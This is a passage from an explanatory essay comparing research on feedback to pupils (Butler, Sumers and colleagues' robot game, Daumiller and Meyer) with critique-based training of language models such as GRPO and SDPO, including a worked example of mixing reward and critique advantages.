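### Why a grade may cancel a comment

In Butler's experiment, pupils who received both a grade and a comment did no better than pupils who received only a grade, and they did worse on the word task. Butler attributes this to a shift from *task involvement*, the wish to get better at the task, to *ego involvement*, the wish to show ability or hide a lack of it. In her view, adding a comment to a grade doesn't prevent this shift.

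Her measure of interest supports a motivational explanation. Pupils rated the tasks on a seven-point scale, and before any feedback every group averaged between 6.0 and 6.4. The pupils expected more feedback in session 2 but not in session 3.

| Feedback | High achievers, session 2 | High achievers, session 3 | Low achievers, session 2 | Low achievers, session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Comments | 6.33 | 6.61 | 6.23 | 6.45 |
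| Grades | 5.62 | 4.47 | 3.52 | 4.39 |
| Both | 5.71 | 4.95 | 4.03 | 4.85 |

High achievers stayed fairly interested while they expected another grade and lost interest once they no longer did. Low achievers were least interested when they expected another grade. Adding comments hardly changed this pattern. The information in the feedback can't easily explain it, but it makes sense if high achievers enjoyed the chance to earn a good grade and low achievers dreaded a bad one.

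Pupils' memories suggest that attention also played a part. Among those who received both a grade and a comment, 87% remembered the grade, about twice as many as remembered any of the comment.

Psychologists disagree about the exact motive. Ryan and Deci (1989), in *Bridging the Research Traditions of Task/Ego Involvement and Intrinsic/Extrinsic Motivation*, argue that an earlier paper by Butler misrepresented their theory that people lose interest when they feel a reward controls them. The dispute matters little for models because both explanations depend on how a person feels about being graded.

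Nor does a grade always cancel a comment, even for people. Page's pupils benefited from comments that came with grades.

A scalar reward can't distract a model from a critique in this way, but it can outweigh one. Suppose a developer mixes GRPO's advantages with SDPO's, using weights of 0.9 and 0.1. In the numbers example, "Don't include n" gave the plus sign in `range(1, n + 1)` an SDPO advantage of −2.89. If the automatic tests miss the mistake, the attempt might get a GRPO advantage of +0.75. The combined advantage is then

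0.9 × 0.75 − 0.1 × 2.89 = 0.39

Training would therefore make the mistake more likely despite the critique. The developer can fix this by changing the relative weights of the reward and the critique, whereas a teacher can't control how much attention a pupil gives her grade. Song and colleagues trained models on rewards and critiques together, and these models produced better first attempts than models trained on rewards alone, so a reward doesn't always cancel the effect of a critique.

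### Would a model gain more from blunt critique?

A model has no pride to protect, so it plausibly avoids some of the harm that blunt critique does to people and may gain more from such critique than a person would. That alone is no reason to expect a model to learn more from blunt critique than from polite critique, because removing a source of harm only makes the two equal. Blunt critique would need some further advantage to work better.

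The best argument for blunt critique is that it saves space. Critics often work to a length limit, and omitting compliments leaves more room for the diagnosis and the fix. But "blunt" can also mean insulting, and insults take up space just as praise does. Baron's destructive comments were blunt in this second sense and gave students very little information about how to improve.

Tone could also affect a model for reasons unrelated to pride. A model learns to write from human text, in which people often respond to insults by apologising or arguing. A self-teacher with an insulting critique in its prompt might give more probability to apologetic wording, and self-distillation could then teach the model to apologise when nobody has complained. Luo and colleagues' model solved far fewer problems with harsh criticism in its prompt than with praise, because training had paired criticism with bad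 attempts. A model's response to tone therefore depends on its training, and developers can't assume that it will ignore tone.

If the policy never receives the critique as input, as in Text2Grad, the critique's tone can affect training only by changing the reward model's scores. For methods that put the critique in a prompt, researchers could test the effect of tone directly by writing the same diagnosis and fix in polite, plain and insulting versions, training a copy of the model on each, and comparing the copies on new problems without critiques.

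### The same comments for people and programs

*Learning Rewards from Linguistic Feedback* (Sumers, Ho and colleagues, 2020) compared people with artificial learners in a game. The learner had eight seconds to steer a robot and collect coloured shapes, without knowing which were valuable. A teacher who could see the values then sent chat messages, and the learner tried again on a new level. The team first ran ten rounds with each of 104 pairs of people, then replaced the human learners with three programs.

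Two of the programs estimated how positive a message was and which objects it concerned. They treated "Good job" as praise for everything the learner had just collected, much as a scalar reward credits a whole attempt, but applied "The light-blue squares are high valued" only to light-blue squares. Of the two, the "literal" program used only the sentiment a message stated. The "pragmatic" program added the assumptions that a teacher who names an object without comment is recommending it and that objects the teacher doesn't mention aren't worth collecting. The third program was a small neural network trained on the human games.

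The table gives average scores as a percentage of the maximum score. In the replayed condition, the programs received messages that teachers had written to human learners.

| Learner | Replayed messages | Live teacher |
|---|---|---|
| Literal program | 30.6 | 34.7 |
| Neural network | 25.3 | 35.0 |
| Pragmatic program | 38.2 | 42.8 |
| People | Not tested | 44.3 |

The pragmatic program nearly matched people when it learned from a live teacher, but it was six points behind them when it learned from messages meant for someone else. The comparison favored people, because they also saw their score after each round and the programs didn't.

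Sumers and colleagues also tested the programs on one kind of message at a time, which gives the most useful result for the comparison with rewards. The pragmatic program scored 58.2 after descriptive messages, such as those about light-blue squares, and 50.4 after evaluative ones, such as "Good job". Messages cannot affect the program's morale, so the difference must come from the information and how the program used it. This supports the claim that comments can help through their information alone. However, the game suits descriptive comments, because a fact about light-blue squares stays true on every level.

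The literal program scored only 40.6 after descriptive messages. Much of their value therefore depended on the learner's assumptions about what people mean.

People and programs also failed in different ways. Some human learners didn't listen, which frustrated their teachers. The neural network processed every message but misread descriptive comments with negative wording because it had seen too few of them in training. The parallel with today's language models is loose, because they have seen far more criticism than this small network had, and none of the three programs learned by training a language model on critiques.

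### What a person can do with a comment

Daumiller and Meyer (2026), in *Advancing feedback research in educational psychology*, describe four stages in a learner's response to feedback. The learner has to notice, read, make sense of and accept the feedback, and then decides whether to act on it, a choice that a model in training does not have.

That guarantees a response, but it also removes a safeguard. In peer review, secondary students were more likely to act on good comments than on bad ones, whereas a wrong critique can directly change a model's weights. Some training methods, such as SDPO, offer partial protection. In SDPO, feedback affects the model only through the self-teacher's probabilities, so a comment that doesn't change them has no effect. But if bad advice shifts those probabilities, no later step keeps it from affecting the model.

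A person can also ask what a comment meant. Daumiller and Meyer treat feedback as a dialogue in which the giver and the receiver influence each other. *Show or Tell?* (2020) shows why this matters when the two can't see all the same things. Human teachers who could see what the learner saw used shared visual features to explain a general concept. Teachers with only a partly shared view struggled to find common references and resorted to giving the values of single objects. Demonstrations were less precise than language but more robust to differences in view.

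In most of the training methods covered so far, the critic writes feedback once and gets no sign of whether the model interpreted it correctly. Critics trained on the learner's revisions are an exception. In Sumers and colleagues' game, live teachers could adapt their messages to what the program had just done. Their advantage over replayed messages grew over the rounds, but the overall difference wasn't statistically significant.

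Models can make up for sparse feedback through repetition, but repetition also amplifies a critic's tendencies. In Luo and colleagues' work, for example, the critic's praise for concise answers destabilised training. A pupil told to "be concise" in every lesson would presumably stop cutting before her essay became useless.

People can also learn a lot from one comment. An employee whose boss asks her once to leave emojis out of emails will usually keep using them with friends. Models trained on comments like this often applied them too widely. The programs in the shape-collecting game could generalise from a single message, but only because their designers had built in the assumption that value depended on colour and shape. A language model has to learn which features of a situation matter.

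### Which premises the human evidence supports

Two of the five premises are about people. One is that comments teach more than marks, and the other is that they do so through the information they contain. Human evidence is relevant to models only where both premises are true, as when Butler's pupils improved on the specific thing their comment mentioned. Even then, the effect should not be expected to be the same size in models, because part of the human effect was motivational.

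Only evidence from models can show what a scalar reward leaves out and whether training can make the benefit of a critique last. Research on people can suggest how to test for a lasting benefit and what might go wrong, such as a loss of exploration. But a pupil's memory of a comment is too different from a change in a model's weights for success in one to predict success in the other.

Whether critiques are accurate enough also depends on the learner. A pupil can ignore a classmate's bad advice, so an error rate that does little harm in peer review could still spoil a training run.
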